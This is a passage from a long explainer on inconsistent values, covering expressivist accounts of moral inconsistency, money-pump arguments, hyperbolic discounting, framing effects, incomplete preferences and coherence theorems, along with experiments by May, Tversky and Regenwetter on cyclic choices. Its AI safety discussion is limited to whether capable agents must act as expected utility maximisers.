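Expressivists usually add a second attitude besides disapproval, tolerance, and say that someone who thinks murder is not wrong tolerates it. Schroeder objects that this doesn't explain why nobody can consistently hold both attitudes towards the same thing. Contradictory beliefs are the same attitude towards incompatible contents, whereas disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes towards the same content. The problem grows with longer sentences, because "Murder is wrong and stealing is wrong" requires another attitude, its negation requires one more,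 and so on without end.

### Blackburn: attitudes that cannot all be satisfied

Simon Blackburn's first proposal, in *Spreading the Word* (1984), was meant to cover arguments like one that Peter Geach had used against this kind of view:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. Therefore, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

As Schroeder explains, Blackburn thought that accepting a conditional such as line 2 means endorsing a way of being in which you think lying is wrong only if you also think getting your brother to lie is wrong. Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but rejects line 3 fails to live up to something they endorse. In *Misunderstandings Made Manifest* (1989), Wright objects that this is only a moral shortcoming. A miser who admires generosity also fails to live up to something he endorses, but he does not contradict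 himself.

In 1988 Blackburn asked instead whether a person's attitudes could all be satisfied together. Roughly, they are consistent if the person's goals could all be met at once, and if each thing the person tolerates could happen while those goals are met. This resembles von Wright's test for permissions. It also gives a reason why disapproving of murder conflicts with tolerating it, since murder cannot happen if nobody murders.

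But attitudes that cannot all be satisfied are not always inconsistent. Baker and Woods, in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*, point out that a person can fear both that someone escaped and that he didn't. Philosophers disagree about whether conflicting desires are inconsistent. Someone who wants both to leave home and to stay is ambivalent, but may not be making a mistake. Blackburn therefore has to show that moral attitudes are more like intentions than like fears, and he can't show this just by pointing out that they can't all be satisfied.

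### Gibbard: plans that nobody can carry out

Gibbard thinks that judging what you ought to do is much like planning what to do. He treats a judgement about what someone else ought to do as a plan for being in their position, so you can have a plan for what to do if you were Brutus on the Ides of March.

Gibbard gives the example of planning to be at his lecture in Berkeley and planning to be on top of Mount Kenya on the same day. If he is right that he can't be in both places, he will fail to carry out one of the plans whatever he does. Nobody will ever be in a position to carry out the plan for Brutus, so Gibbard also gives a more general definition. A complete contingency plan covers every situation a person could be in. A set of plans is inconsistent if every complete contingency plan conflicts with something in the set. This is similar to the test for preferences, with complete contingency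 plans in place of rankings.

Schroeder argues that an earlier version of this account fails to solve the negation problem. That version used imaginary planners who had decided for or against every act, and for such planners "murder is not wrong" amounts to "not murdering is wrong". James Dreier suggested allowing the planners to be indifferent. In his 2007 lectures, Gibbard also allows ties, and he treats thinking that an act is okay as ruling out a preference for any alternative. But ruling out a preference and having it are different attitudes, so Schroeder can still ask why they conflict.

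A more serious objection is that some ought-judgements seem coherent even though nobody could act on all of them. Shea, in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, describes Claire, whose uncle is in hospital. The best thing Claire could do is drive there and visit him, but whenever she drives there, she has a massage at the spa next door instead. Her alternative is to stay at home and phone him. Many people would say that Claire ought to visit and also, because she won't, that she ought to stay at home and phone. No plan for Claire includes both, so on Gibbard's account these people are incoherent.

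Gibbard could answer that only the first judgement is correct, because people ought to follow the best course open to them even when we can foresee that they won't. Some moral philosophers, called possibilists, accept this view. Others, called actualists, compare what would actually happen if Claire set out with what would happen if she stayed at home. Shea objects that an account of what ought-judgements *are* should not make one side of this moral dispute incoherent. The same objection applies to dilemmas. If ought-judgements are plans, then anyone who thinks that Ada ought to go to the circus and ought to go to the meeting is incoherent, and the long debate about agglomeration and inheritance was unnecessary.

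### Schroeder: a single attitude

Schroeder's solution is to split disapproval into two parts. The first is a general positive attitude that he calls being for, and the second is what the person is for. To disapprove of murder is to be for blaming people for murder. This creates the missing place for "not":

- Jon is *not* for blaming people for murder. (He does not think that murder is wrong.)
- Jon is for *not* blaming people for murder. (He thinks that murder is not wrong.)
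- Jon is for blaming people for *not* murdering. (He thinks that not murdering is wrong.)

On this account, thinking that murder is wrong conflicts with thinking that it isn't, because blaming people for murder is incompatible with not blaming them for it. The account no longer treats tolerance as a separate attitude.

The same method explains Geach's argument. Let A be blaming people for lying and B be blaming people for getting their little brothers to lie. Someone who accepts the premises is for A and for "B or not A". If they reject the conclusion, they are also for "not B". But A, "B or not A" and "not B" cannot all hold, so the three attitudes are inconsistent if being for something works like intending it.

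This solution requires Schroeder to say that ordinary beliefs are a kind of being for too. Otherwise he could not explain in the same way why "murder is wrong and grass is green" is inconsistent with both "murder is not wrong" and "grass is not green". That is a strange result for expressivists, who usually start from a sharp division between beliefs and desires. In *Being For*, his book on the proposal, Schroeder also argues that no account with these advantages can be extended to tense or to words such as "might" and "must". He concludes that expressivism is coherent and interesting, but false.

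Baker and Woods think that expressivists can avoid this problem, because attitudes can conflict without having incompatible contents. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that it won't. These attitudes are inconsistent, but confidence levels of 60% and 40% in the same two possibilities would be consistent. Preference cycles are another of their examples, since we can't name anything that someone like the diner wants most.

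Baker and Woods also argue that the term "inconsistency-transmitting" only names the feature, and that Schroeder still has to explain why belief and intention have it when fear does not. They suggest that the difference may depend on what each attitude does. Beliefs represent the world, intentions direct action and preferences direct choice, and they are bound to do this badly when they are inconsistent. If so, disapproval and tolerance might conflict for a similar reason. This reply is promising, but they do not try to build the full theory of moral language that expressivists would need.

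### The realist's explanation and its price

Moral realists have a much simpler answer to the negation problem, because they think ought-judgements are beliefs about moral facts. "Murder is wrong" and "murder is not wrong" cannot both be true, just as "grass is green" and "grass is not green" cannot, and realists don't need any new attitudes to explain the conflict.

Moral realists have to explain what moral facts are and how people know about them. Gibbard argues that a scientific account of human beings would include people making moral judgements, but no facts that made those judgements correct and no faculty for perceiving such facts. According to Shiller's *A Primitive Solution to the Negation Problem*, expressivists avoid the realist's metaphysics but lose the explanations that depend on representing the world.

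The realist's explanation also covers less than it seems to. OA and O¬A are not formal contradictories, so both could be true if there are moral dilemmas. Truth alone therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with accepting both. Nor does it explain what is wrong with the diner's preferences, unless preferring onions to pineapple means believing that onions are better. And people often suppose, for the sake of argument, things they believe to be false without being inconsistent, so realists also need to say what is special about belief.

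### What every side can accept

We can check whether ought-judgements can all be satisfied together, even if they are neither true nor false. Von Wright's test compares descriptions of what each judgement requires, and those descriptions are true or false. Ada's two obligations fail the test, and so do the two officers' orders. Actualists and believers in dilemmas can agree that nobody could satisfy all of these judgements, while denying that the judgements are incoherent. Even a follower of Hume can accept that no utility function fits the diner's preferences, since that is a fact about numbers.

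The test does not explain why an agent should mind failing it. People who discover that two of their beliefs contradict each other learn that at least one is false. If they discover that their ought-judgements can't all be satisfied, they learn only that they will fail to satisfy at least one, which someone who believes in dilemmas may have expected. Inconsistency may do practical harm when the agent has to act, such as a sure loss of money, but it is harder to see how inconsistent plans for what to do if they were Brutus would harm anyone who holds them.

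## How do inconsistent values show up in choices?

Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money. Take the diner whose pizza preferences form a cycle. Suppose the diner has an onion pizza and will pay a cent to exchange any pizza for one they like better. A waiter makes three offers:

1. A mushroom pizza for the onion pizza and one cent. The diner prefers mushrooms to onions, so they accept.
2. A pineapple pizza for the mushroom pizza and one cent. The diner prefers pineapple to mushrooms, so they accept.
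3. An onion pizza for the pineapple pizza and one cent. The diner prefers onions to pineapple, so they accept.

The diner has an onion pizza again and has lost three cents. Their preferences haven't changed, so the waiter can start over. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives a similar example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis between the three cities.

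### How reasonable comparisons form a cycle

It may seem that nobody would have preferences like these. But a cycle can come from criteria that are each perfectly consistent. The mathematician Kenneth May tested this on 62 college students in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). He described three possible marriage partners, x, y and z, who ranked as follows:

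| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

The students saw two partners at a time and had to choose one, even if they had no preference. Seventeen of them, about 27%, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May proposed that these students picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. By that rule x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and beauty, and z beats x on beauty and wealth. Guessing is unlikely to explain all 17 cycles, because it would produce cycles in both directions about equally often, and these all went the same way.

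Two criteria are enough to produce circular preferences if a large difference on one can outweigh the other. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a defence of the money-pump argument, opens with an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. The academic chooses the more prestigious post when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. The academic therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. A corrupt dean who charges $20 for each change of contract makes $60 each time the academic completes the cycle.

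Choices between lotteries can form cycles too. Suppose one lottery pays $2, $4 or $9, a second pays $1, $6 or $8, and a third pays $3, $5 or $7, with each prize equally likely. Someone might choose whichever of two lotteries is more likely to pay more. They would then choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, because in each pair the chosen lottery pays more in five of the nine possible combinations of prizes. All three pay $5 on average. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that a cycle can be the most common pattern in people's choices.

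Choices can also form a cycle even when the preferences behind them don't. For example, someone may be unable to compare a Fabergé egg with their long-lost wedding album, and a dollar more or less may not change that. If forced to choose, they may take the album over the egg on one occasion, and the egg with a one-dollar fee over the album on another. They would also take the egg without the fee over the egg with it. These three choices form a cycle, but only the last one reflects a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues more generally that forced choices between incomparable options can make a fully rational agent look less than rational. It also criticizes the usual practice of forcing such choices when collecting preference data to train AI systems.

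### Reversals over time

People often plan to do one thing and then do another when the time comes. One explanation is the way they discount later rewards, which means giving them less weight than immediate ones. Suppose an agent values a payment of V dollars after a delay of D days at V/(1+D). Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe this formula as the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. It has the following effect:

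- $10 now is worth 10/1 = 10, and $15 tomorrow is worth 15/2 = 7.5. The agent prefers the $10.
- $10 in ten days is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and $15 in eleven days is worth 15/12 = 1.25. The agent prefers the $15.

After ten days, the second choice becomes the same as the first. The agent plans to wait for the $15, values the two payments equally the day before the $10 is due (both are then worth 5), and takes the $10 when it arrives. A dealer could exploit this by charging the agent a small fee today to exchange the $10 for the later $15, and another fee ten days from now to change back.

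Economists usually assume a different formula, V × δ^D, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Under this formula, $10 in ten days is worth 10δ^10 and $15 in eleven days is worth 15δ^11. Dividing both by δ^10 leaves 10 and 15δ, the values the agent compares when the $10 is available immediately. Adding the same delay to both options therefore never reverses the agent's preference. But Miller and Yampolskiy point out that economists adopted this formula because it is easy to work with. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

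Whether a reversal is an inconsistency depends on whether we consider one moment or several. On any given day the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so a utility function represents them. No single function over dated payments represents the agent's preferences on both days, because the agent's ranking of the same two payments switches. Miller and Yampolskiy compare this to a disagreement between two people, neither of whom has to be irrational. Reversals can still cause trouble. Someone who doesn't know their preferences will reverse may play video games today, sincerely intend to clean their room tomorrow, and do the same every day. Someone who does know may promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow.

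### Choices that depend on the wording

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are worded differently. In the best-known example, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. The other group was told that 400 people would die under the certain option, while the gamble gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the gamble.

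If 400 of the 600 die, 200 survive, so both groups had the same two options. Each person answered only one version, so the experiment didn't show that any individual made contradictory choices. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the people would have switched from the certain option to the gamble when the wording changed, because 72% and 78% add up to 50 points more than 100%. If both choices reflect strict preferences, a utility function for someone who switched would have to give the certain option a number both higher and lower than the gamble's.

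Another explanation, from critics of the completeness axiom, is that people may have no settled ranking between saving 200 people for certain and gambling on saving 600, so the wording tips them one way or the other. They would then have a gap in their preferences rather than a contradiction. One test would be to ask whether they would pay to avoid the gamble under one description and pay to get it under the other. If they would, their preferences seem to be contradictory and not just incomplete.

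### What the pump assumes

According to the money-pump argument, cases like the diner's show that cyclic preferences are irrational. The waiter's three offers leave the diner worse off only if the diner trades whenever they strictly prefer what is on offer, doesn't look ahead, and cares about the money.

A diner could avoid the pump by refusing ever to pay for a better topping. Gustafsson replies that if you strictly prefer one thing to another, you must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some amount, however small, that you would give up to get it. That could be money or anything else you care about losing.

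The assumption that the diner doesn't look ahead is harder to defend. Suppose the waiter makes the same three offers but charges only for the last one, and the diner knows this. The diner can work backwards. They would accept the last offer, because they prefer onions to pineapple by more than a cent. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with an onion pizza and a cent less, while refusing it would leave them with mushrooms, which they prefer. So they would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer then just means exchanging onions for mushrooms, so they accept it and finish with a mushroom pizza, having paid nothing.

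Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a pump that foresight doesn't stop, in which the exploiter keeps repeating offers that the agent has turned down. That pump has a weakness of its own. To work out what to do, the agent has to assume that they would still choose rationally after having already made an irrational choice, and it isn't clear why they should. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption. In the version in Gustafsson's book, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump, the diner has an onion pizza and knows that the waiter will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as the diner accepts one:

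1. Pay a cent and keep the onion pizza.
2. Exchange the onion pizza for a pineapple one, free of charge.
3. Exchange the onion pizza for a mushroom one, free of charge.

The diner would accept the third offer, because they prefer mushrooms to onions. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with mushrooms, and they would rather have pineapple, so they would accept it. Refusing the first offer would then leave them with pineapple. Because they look ahead to this outcome and prefer onions to pineapple by more than a cent, they accept the first offer and pay a cent to keep a pizza they could have kept for nothing. If a further cent never changes the diner's preferences, a longer series of offers can make them pay more than a million dollars.

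Nobody is likely to meet a waiter like this. Gustafsson thinks that doesn't matter, because whether your preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom you happen to meet. So the argument is about whether the preferences are defective, not whether people who have them will go broke.

### Sticking to a plan

The diner could also avoid all of these pumps by deciding at the start to refuse everything and then doing so. Decision theorists call this resolute choice.

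Gustafsson objects that by the third offer, a resolute diner has to choose onions over mushrooms while preferring mushrooms. If the diner prefers mushrooms all things considered, the choice is irrational. If making the plan changed the diner's preferences so that they now prefer onions, then the diner had to give up the cyclic preferences to escape the pump, as the argument recommends. The diner might instead dislike breaking plans or being exploited, but Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about these things for their own sake, since by the third offer the earlier offers are gone and only a sunk cost remains.

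These replies depend on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still open should affect whether a choice is rational. This is natural for anyone who already accepts expected utility theory, but someone who keeps a resolution to stop smoking, even though they would enjoy this particular cigarette, may not accept it. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, similarly objects that the formal versions of money pump arguments rely on very unrealistic assumptions about agents. The post claims only that these arguments are a poor way to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences, not that such preferences are fine.

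### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety often make the broader claim that coherence theorems show an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. If this is right, we should expect very capable AI systems to behave like expected utility maximisers.

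The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The theorems people cite prove other things. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects the four axioms to a utility function and doesn't mention dominated strategies. Neither do the similar theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but the problem is those agents' degrees of belief, not their preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

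Money-pump arguments about preferences and losses aren't theorems, because they need substantial assumptions about what a rational agent would do. Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for the other axioms too, including one against the Allais choices. But his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so much of his case depends on whether there is a good money pump against incomplete preferences.

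None of this helps the pizza diner. Gustafsson's pump against cycles doesn't assume completeness, and Thornley doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are harmless.

### A rule for agents with gaps

The simplest money pump against incomplete preferences uses an egg and an album. Someone who owns the egg can trade it for the album, then trade the album back for the egg with a one-dollar fee. In neither trade do they prefer what they have to what they're offered, so they might accept both and end up a dollar worse off. But their preferences don't require them to accept either trade, and they could keep the album after the first.

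Thornley proposes that such agents should never choose an option they like less than one they turned down earlier. The owner turned down the egg without a fee, so this rule forbids taking the egg with a fee. Thornley also argues that the rule never makes agents choose against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the options they will face. A conflict could arise only if an agent had turned down some option X and now faced one option worse than X and another that was worse still. An agent who looked ahead would have seen that every later option was worse than X, and would have taken X.

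Gustafsson has a stronger pump, in which the owner of the egg knows that up to four offers are coming. As before, accepting one ends the series:

1. Pay one dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay a one-dollar fee.

The owner might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the album with a fee and can't lead to anything they prefer to the album, so a cautious owner would accept it. At the second offer, they might choose either the egg with a two-dollar fee or the album. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying two dollars and can't lead to anything they prefer to the egg with a one-dollar fee, so a cautious owner would accept it and pay a dollar for an egg they could have kept for free.

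Thornley's rule also defeats this pump. An owner who follows it won't pay two dollars after refusing to pay one, or pay for the album after refusing it. Knowing this, the owner can safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson accepts that a requirement to keep to one's plans would block the argument, but sees nothing irrational about breaking the plan at the last offer, when the alternatives that made the plan attractive are gone. That may be a good reason to deny that rationality *requires* the rule, but Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do, and for that purpose it is enough that an agent could follow the rule without making itself worse off.

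### Trades that nobody can foresee

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell defend the link between utility functions and avoiding losses in *Why Not Subagents* (2023). They consider an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but can't compare either with anchovy. If it accepts only clear improvements, it will never give up mushroom for anchovy, even when it could then exchange the anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such agents tend to commit in advance to certain trades, which in effect completes their preferences.

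Thornley replied in the comments that an agent that knows about both trades can make both. Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley then treated the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pepperoni offer will come, and the agent would accept it with probability p. Giving up the mushroom pizza then yields pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. If the agent prefers either this lottery or the mushroom pizza, it should choose the one it prefers. If it has no preference between them, neither choice is dominated. Thornley accepts that a designer who knew which trades were likely might do better by giving the agent complete preferences. But the agent may not share the designer's reason for making that change.

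*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley with a proof. It describes an agent whose preferences may have gaps but have no cycles containing a strict preference. At each point, the agent rules out any remaining plan that is worse than an acceptable plan it had earlier. The proof shows that this agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

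Critics suspect that an agent like this ends up with complete preferences anyway, because each choice it makes between options it can't compare restricts what it can choose later. In response, the article gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay. A commenter objected that the rule only moves the completion to the first step, after which the agent acts as though its preferences were complete. Both descriptions seem right. A utility function that ranks hay above water fits everything the mule does on a single walk. The only sign that its preferences are incomplete is that it could just as well have gone to the water.

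### A theorem without trades

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth tries to show that coherence has little to do with exploiters. Suppose Omohundro's traveller can reach any of the three cities each day and cares only about where they are on Sunday. Their policy is to go from San Jose to San Francisco, from San Francisco to Oakland, and from Oakland to San Jose. What must each city be worth to the traveller for this policy to be the best one?

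On Saturday, a traveller in San Jose chooses San Francisco when all three cities are available, so San Francisco must be at least as good as the others. A traveller in San Francisco chooses Oakland, so Oakland must also be at least as good as the others, and by the same reasoning so must San Jose. All three must therefore have the same value. Whatever the taxis charge, the policy is optimal only for someone who doesn't care where they end up. In general, if an agent chooses A over B from one starting point and B over A from another, A and B must have equal value. The theorem is that a policy is optimal only for a constant utility function if and only if such ties link all the final outcomes.

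Wentworth explicitly assumes that nothing happens by chance, that the agent always knows what state the world is in, and that it has no memory apart from that state. The agent also cares only about the final state, and the argument depends heavily on this assumption. If the traveller could also value the journey, a love of taxi rides would make the policy optimal. Wentworth uses this to answer the common criticism that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function. The criticism is correct if the function can reward each step as it happens, but not if it covers only distant outcomes.

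The theorem doesn't refute Thornley, however. It shows that certain policies fit only a constant utility function, but not that the agent loses anything. If the traveller can't compare the three cities, they never end up in a city they like less than another. Thornley's rule also requires an agent to remember the options it has turned down, and an agent in this theorem can do that only if the state of the world includes a record of them.

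### A loss by whose standard?

The pizza diner prefers an onion pizza and three cents to an onion pizza alone, so by that preference the waiter's offers left them worse off. Yet their preferences about toppings made each exchange an improvement worth more than a cent. It isn't obvious why the diner should trust the preference about money and revise one of those about toppings. One participant in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents* wondered whether a short-sighted agent with cyclic preferences would care about its losses at all, since it gets what it prefers at every step.

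One inconsistency can spread to an agent's other preferences. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, is by implication indifferent between $1 and $2. If they followed every such implication, they would soon have to treat nearly everything as equally good, including becoming more consistent and becoming less so. People with a few inconsistent preferences don't do this, but the example shows that an agent's inconsistent preferences won't necessarily give it a reason to reject them. Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free, and an agent with cyclic preferences may not agree.

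The participant who raised the question suggested that the pressure to be consistent comes from outside the agent. If evolution, a designer or a training process penalises losses, agents whose choices go in cycles will become rare, whether or not they mind cycling. This prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show that such an agent is making a mistake by its own standards.

Inconsistent preferences can also show up without the waiter or the money, when the diner is simply choosing from a menu. They are about to order onions when they notice mushrooms, which they prefer, then pineapple, which they prefer to mushrooms, and then onions again, which they prefer to pineapple. If they order only when nothing on the menu is better, they will never order. A hungry diner would rather have any of the three pizzas than none, so, unlike with the three cents, they can recognise going without pizza as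 a loss before settling which topping is best.

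## When does odd behaviour prove that values are inconsistent?

The pizza diner's preferences are given in the example. With real people, we usually have to infer their preferences from their choices, and choices can form a cycle for several reasons. The person may see a difference between the options that we have missed. They may choose partly at random, make a mistake or change their mind between one choice and the next. Or they may have no preference at all. So a cycle of choices never proves by itself that someone's values are inconsistent. It can be strong evidence, but only with some assumptions about the person.

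### Two ways of staying at home

The philosopher John Broome imagines a traveller called Maurice. Given a choice between home and Rome, Maurice stays at home. Between Rome and a mountaineering trip, he picks Rome, and between mountaineering and home, he picks mountaineering. These choices form a cycle, but Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out a defence that Maurice could give. He thinks that staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone to the mountains, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore sees four options, which he ranks from best to worst:

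1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down the mountains

The economist Amartya Sen gives an example in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. This seems reasonable, because taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves the host with the small one. All three choices fit a single ranking if taking the big apple when it is rude counts as a different outcome from taking it when it isn't.

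Broome worries that anybody could use this defence. Suppose we describe each of the diner's pizzas together with the one they turned down. We can then assign a utility of 1 to "onions instead of pineapple", "pineapple instead of mushrooms" and "mushrooms instead of onions", and 0 to the three opposite choices. This function fits everything the diner does. If the diner had chosen differently, we could have swapped some of the numbers and fitted that too. Transitivity would then rule out nothing, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

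Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to anything else. In the extreme case, where we describe a situation by everything that has happened so far, this function fits any behaviour, even that of someone who buys a ticket to Rome, tears it up and buys another. But we can't write the function down until we know what the agent will do, so it doesn't help us predict anything.

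Broome suggests two ways to avoid the emptiness problem. The first counts two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. If looking like a coward doesn't justify caring how he came to be at home, Maurice's preferences are irrational under either proposal.

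Followers of Hume can't accept either proposal. They think people may prefer anything to anything else as long as their preferences are consistent, but Broome's rules forbid some preferences before we have compared them with any others. Broome accepts that we would have to decide which of Maurice's concerns are reasonable before we could test him for consistency. He concludes that Humeans must either abandon their view or admit that consistency places no limits on how people choose between the options they actually face.

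James Dreier suggests a less drastic answer, which is to ask whether Maurice cares about the relation between the options. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it but doesn't care about that relation, his preferences are irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice prefers "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering, as his ranking implies. Nobody could face this choice, so Maurice has to imagine it. Mamou objects that the test fails for a traveller who makes the same choices because being in Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reason seems as good as Maurice's, but it doesn't imply that she prefers any kind of staying at home to mountaineering.

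Mamou thinks decision theory assumes a description containing everything that matters to the agent. So the right description is partly a question of fact, and we can look for evidence about it. If Maurice worries about looking like a coward, he should be willing to stay at home when nobody would find out about the mountaineering trip. If he still goes to the mountains, his explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. This check depends on whether Maurice has the concern, so a Humean can use it without judging whether the concern is rational. It works only if Maurice commits to an explanation before we see his next choice.

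### When majority choices form a cycle

People often choose differently when they face the same two options again. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to find out whether cycles could survive this variation. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
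| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore small differences in chance and pick the bigger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the table, but to pick the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a short preliminary test and invited back the eight whose answers showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, and by Tversky's calculations five of these cycles were too strong to be due to chance. Another participant explained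 that he took the higher payoff when the chances were close and the higher probability when they weren't. The participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that this can produce a cycle when there isn't one. In their example, a student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She picks whichever is closer to the room where she has just taught:

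| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

After being offered each pair 30 times, she has chosen the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ranking on each day is consistent. The table has the same structure as May's table of marriage partners, with days in place of criteria.

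A mixture of consistent rankings can't produce every pattern, however. Suppose someone ranks x above y 90% of the time and y above z 90% of the time. Each of these fails at most 10% of the time, so both hold at least 80% of the time, and whenever both hold, a consistent ranking also puts x above z. This person must therefore choose x over z at least 80% of the time. In general, if P(x, y) is the proportion of times that someone chooses x over y, a mixture of consistent rankings requires that

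P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

This is called the triangle inequality. For Jim's adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Jim considers switching to another adviser, who chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. This adviser's majority choices form a perfect ranking, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce these percentages. Majority choices can therefore mislead us by forming a cycle when a mixture of consistent rankings could explain the percentages, or by forming a perfect ranking when no mixture could.

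Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e only 15%. This gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over the limit. But with only 20 choices per pair, a mixture could exceed the limit by luck. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that deviations as large as this participant's would occur about a third of the time. Only one of the eight participants deviated significantly, even though Tversky had selected them all because they seemed prone to cycles.

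Regenwetter and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students chose among an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only one student deviated significantly, in both cash sets. Two significant results out of 54 tests is about what we would expect from chance alone.

More recent work suggests that some people do have cyclic preferences. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications. They modelled people as weighing a difference in prize against a difference in chance, which can lead to cycles. For 27 of the 90 people with enough data, they found strong support for a version of the model that breaks the triangle inequality. Only one of the 27 came from the experiment by Regenwetter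 and colleagues. Experimenters had selected 13 of the 90 as prone to cycles, so the share among people in general may be a little lower.

Response times provide another kind of evidence. People usually take longer to decide when they are close to indifferent, and random errors are most likely to reverse these choices. If errors caused most cycles, then most cycles should include at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, found that on average 54% of each person's cycles in one dataset, and 90% in another, consisted entirely of fast choices. This doesn't rule out a mixture of rankings, since Jim's adviser might choose quickly every day. But the paper also found many cycles using a stricter test, which allows for mixtures and any pattern of random error. That test assumes that people decide faster when their preferences are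 stronger.

### Mistakes and changes of mind

Suppose a diner chooses onions over pineapple on Monday, pineapple over mushrooms on Tuesday, and mushrooms over onions on Wednesday. They may have developed a taste for mushrooms on Wednesday morning. To check, we can offer all three choices again that evening. No ranking fits all three original choices, so at least one must change if the diner now has a consistent ranking. If they make the same three choices every time, a single change of taste can't explain the cycle.

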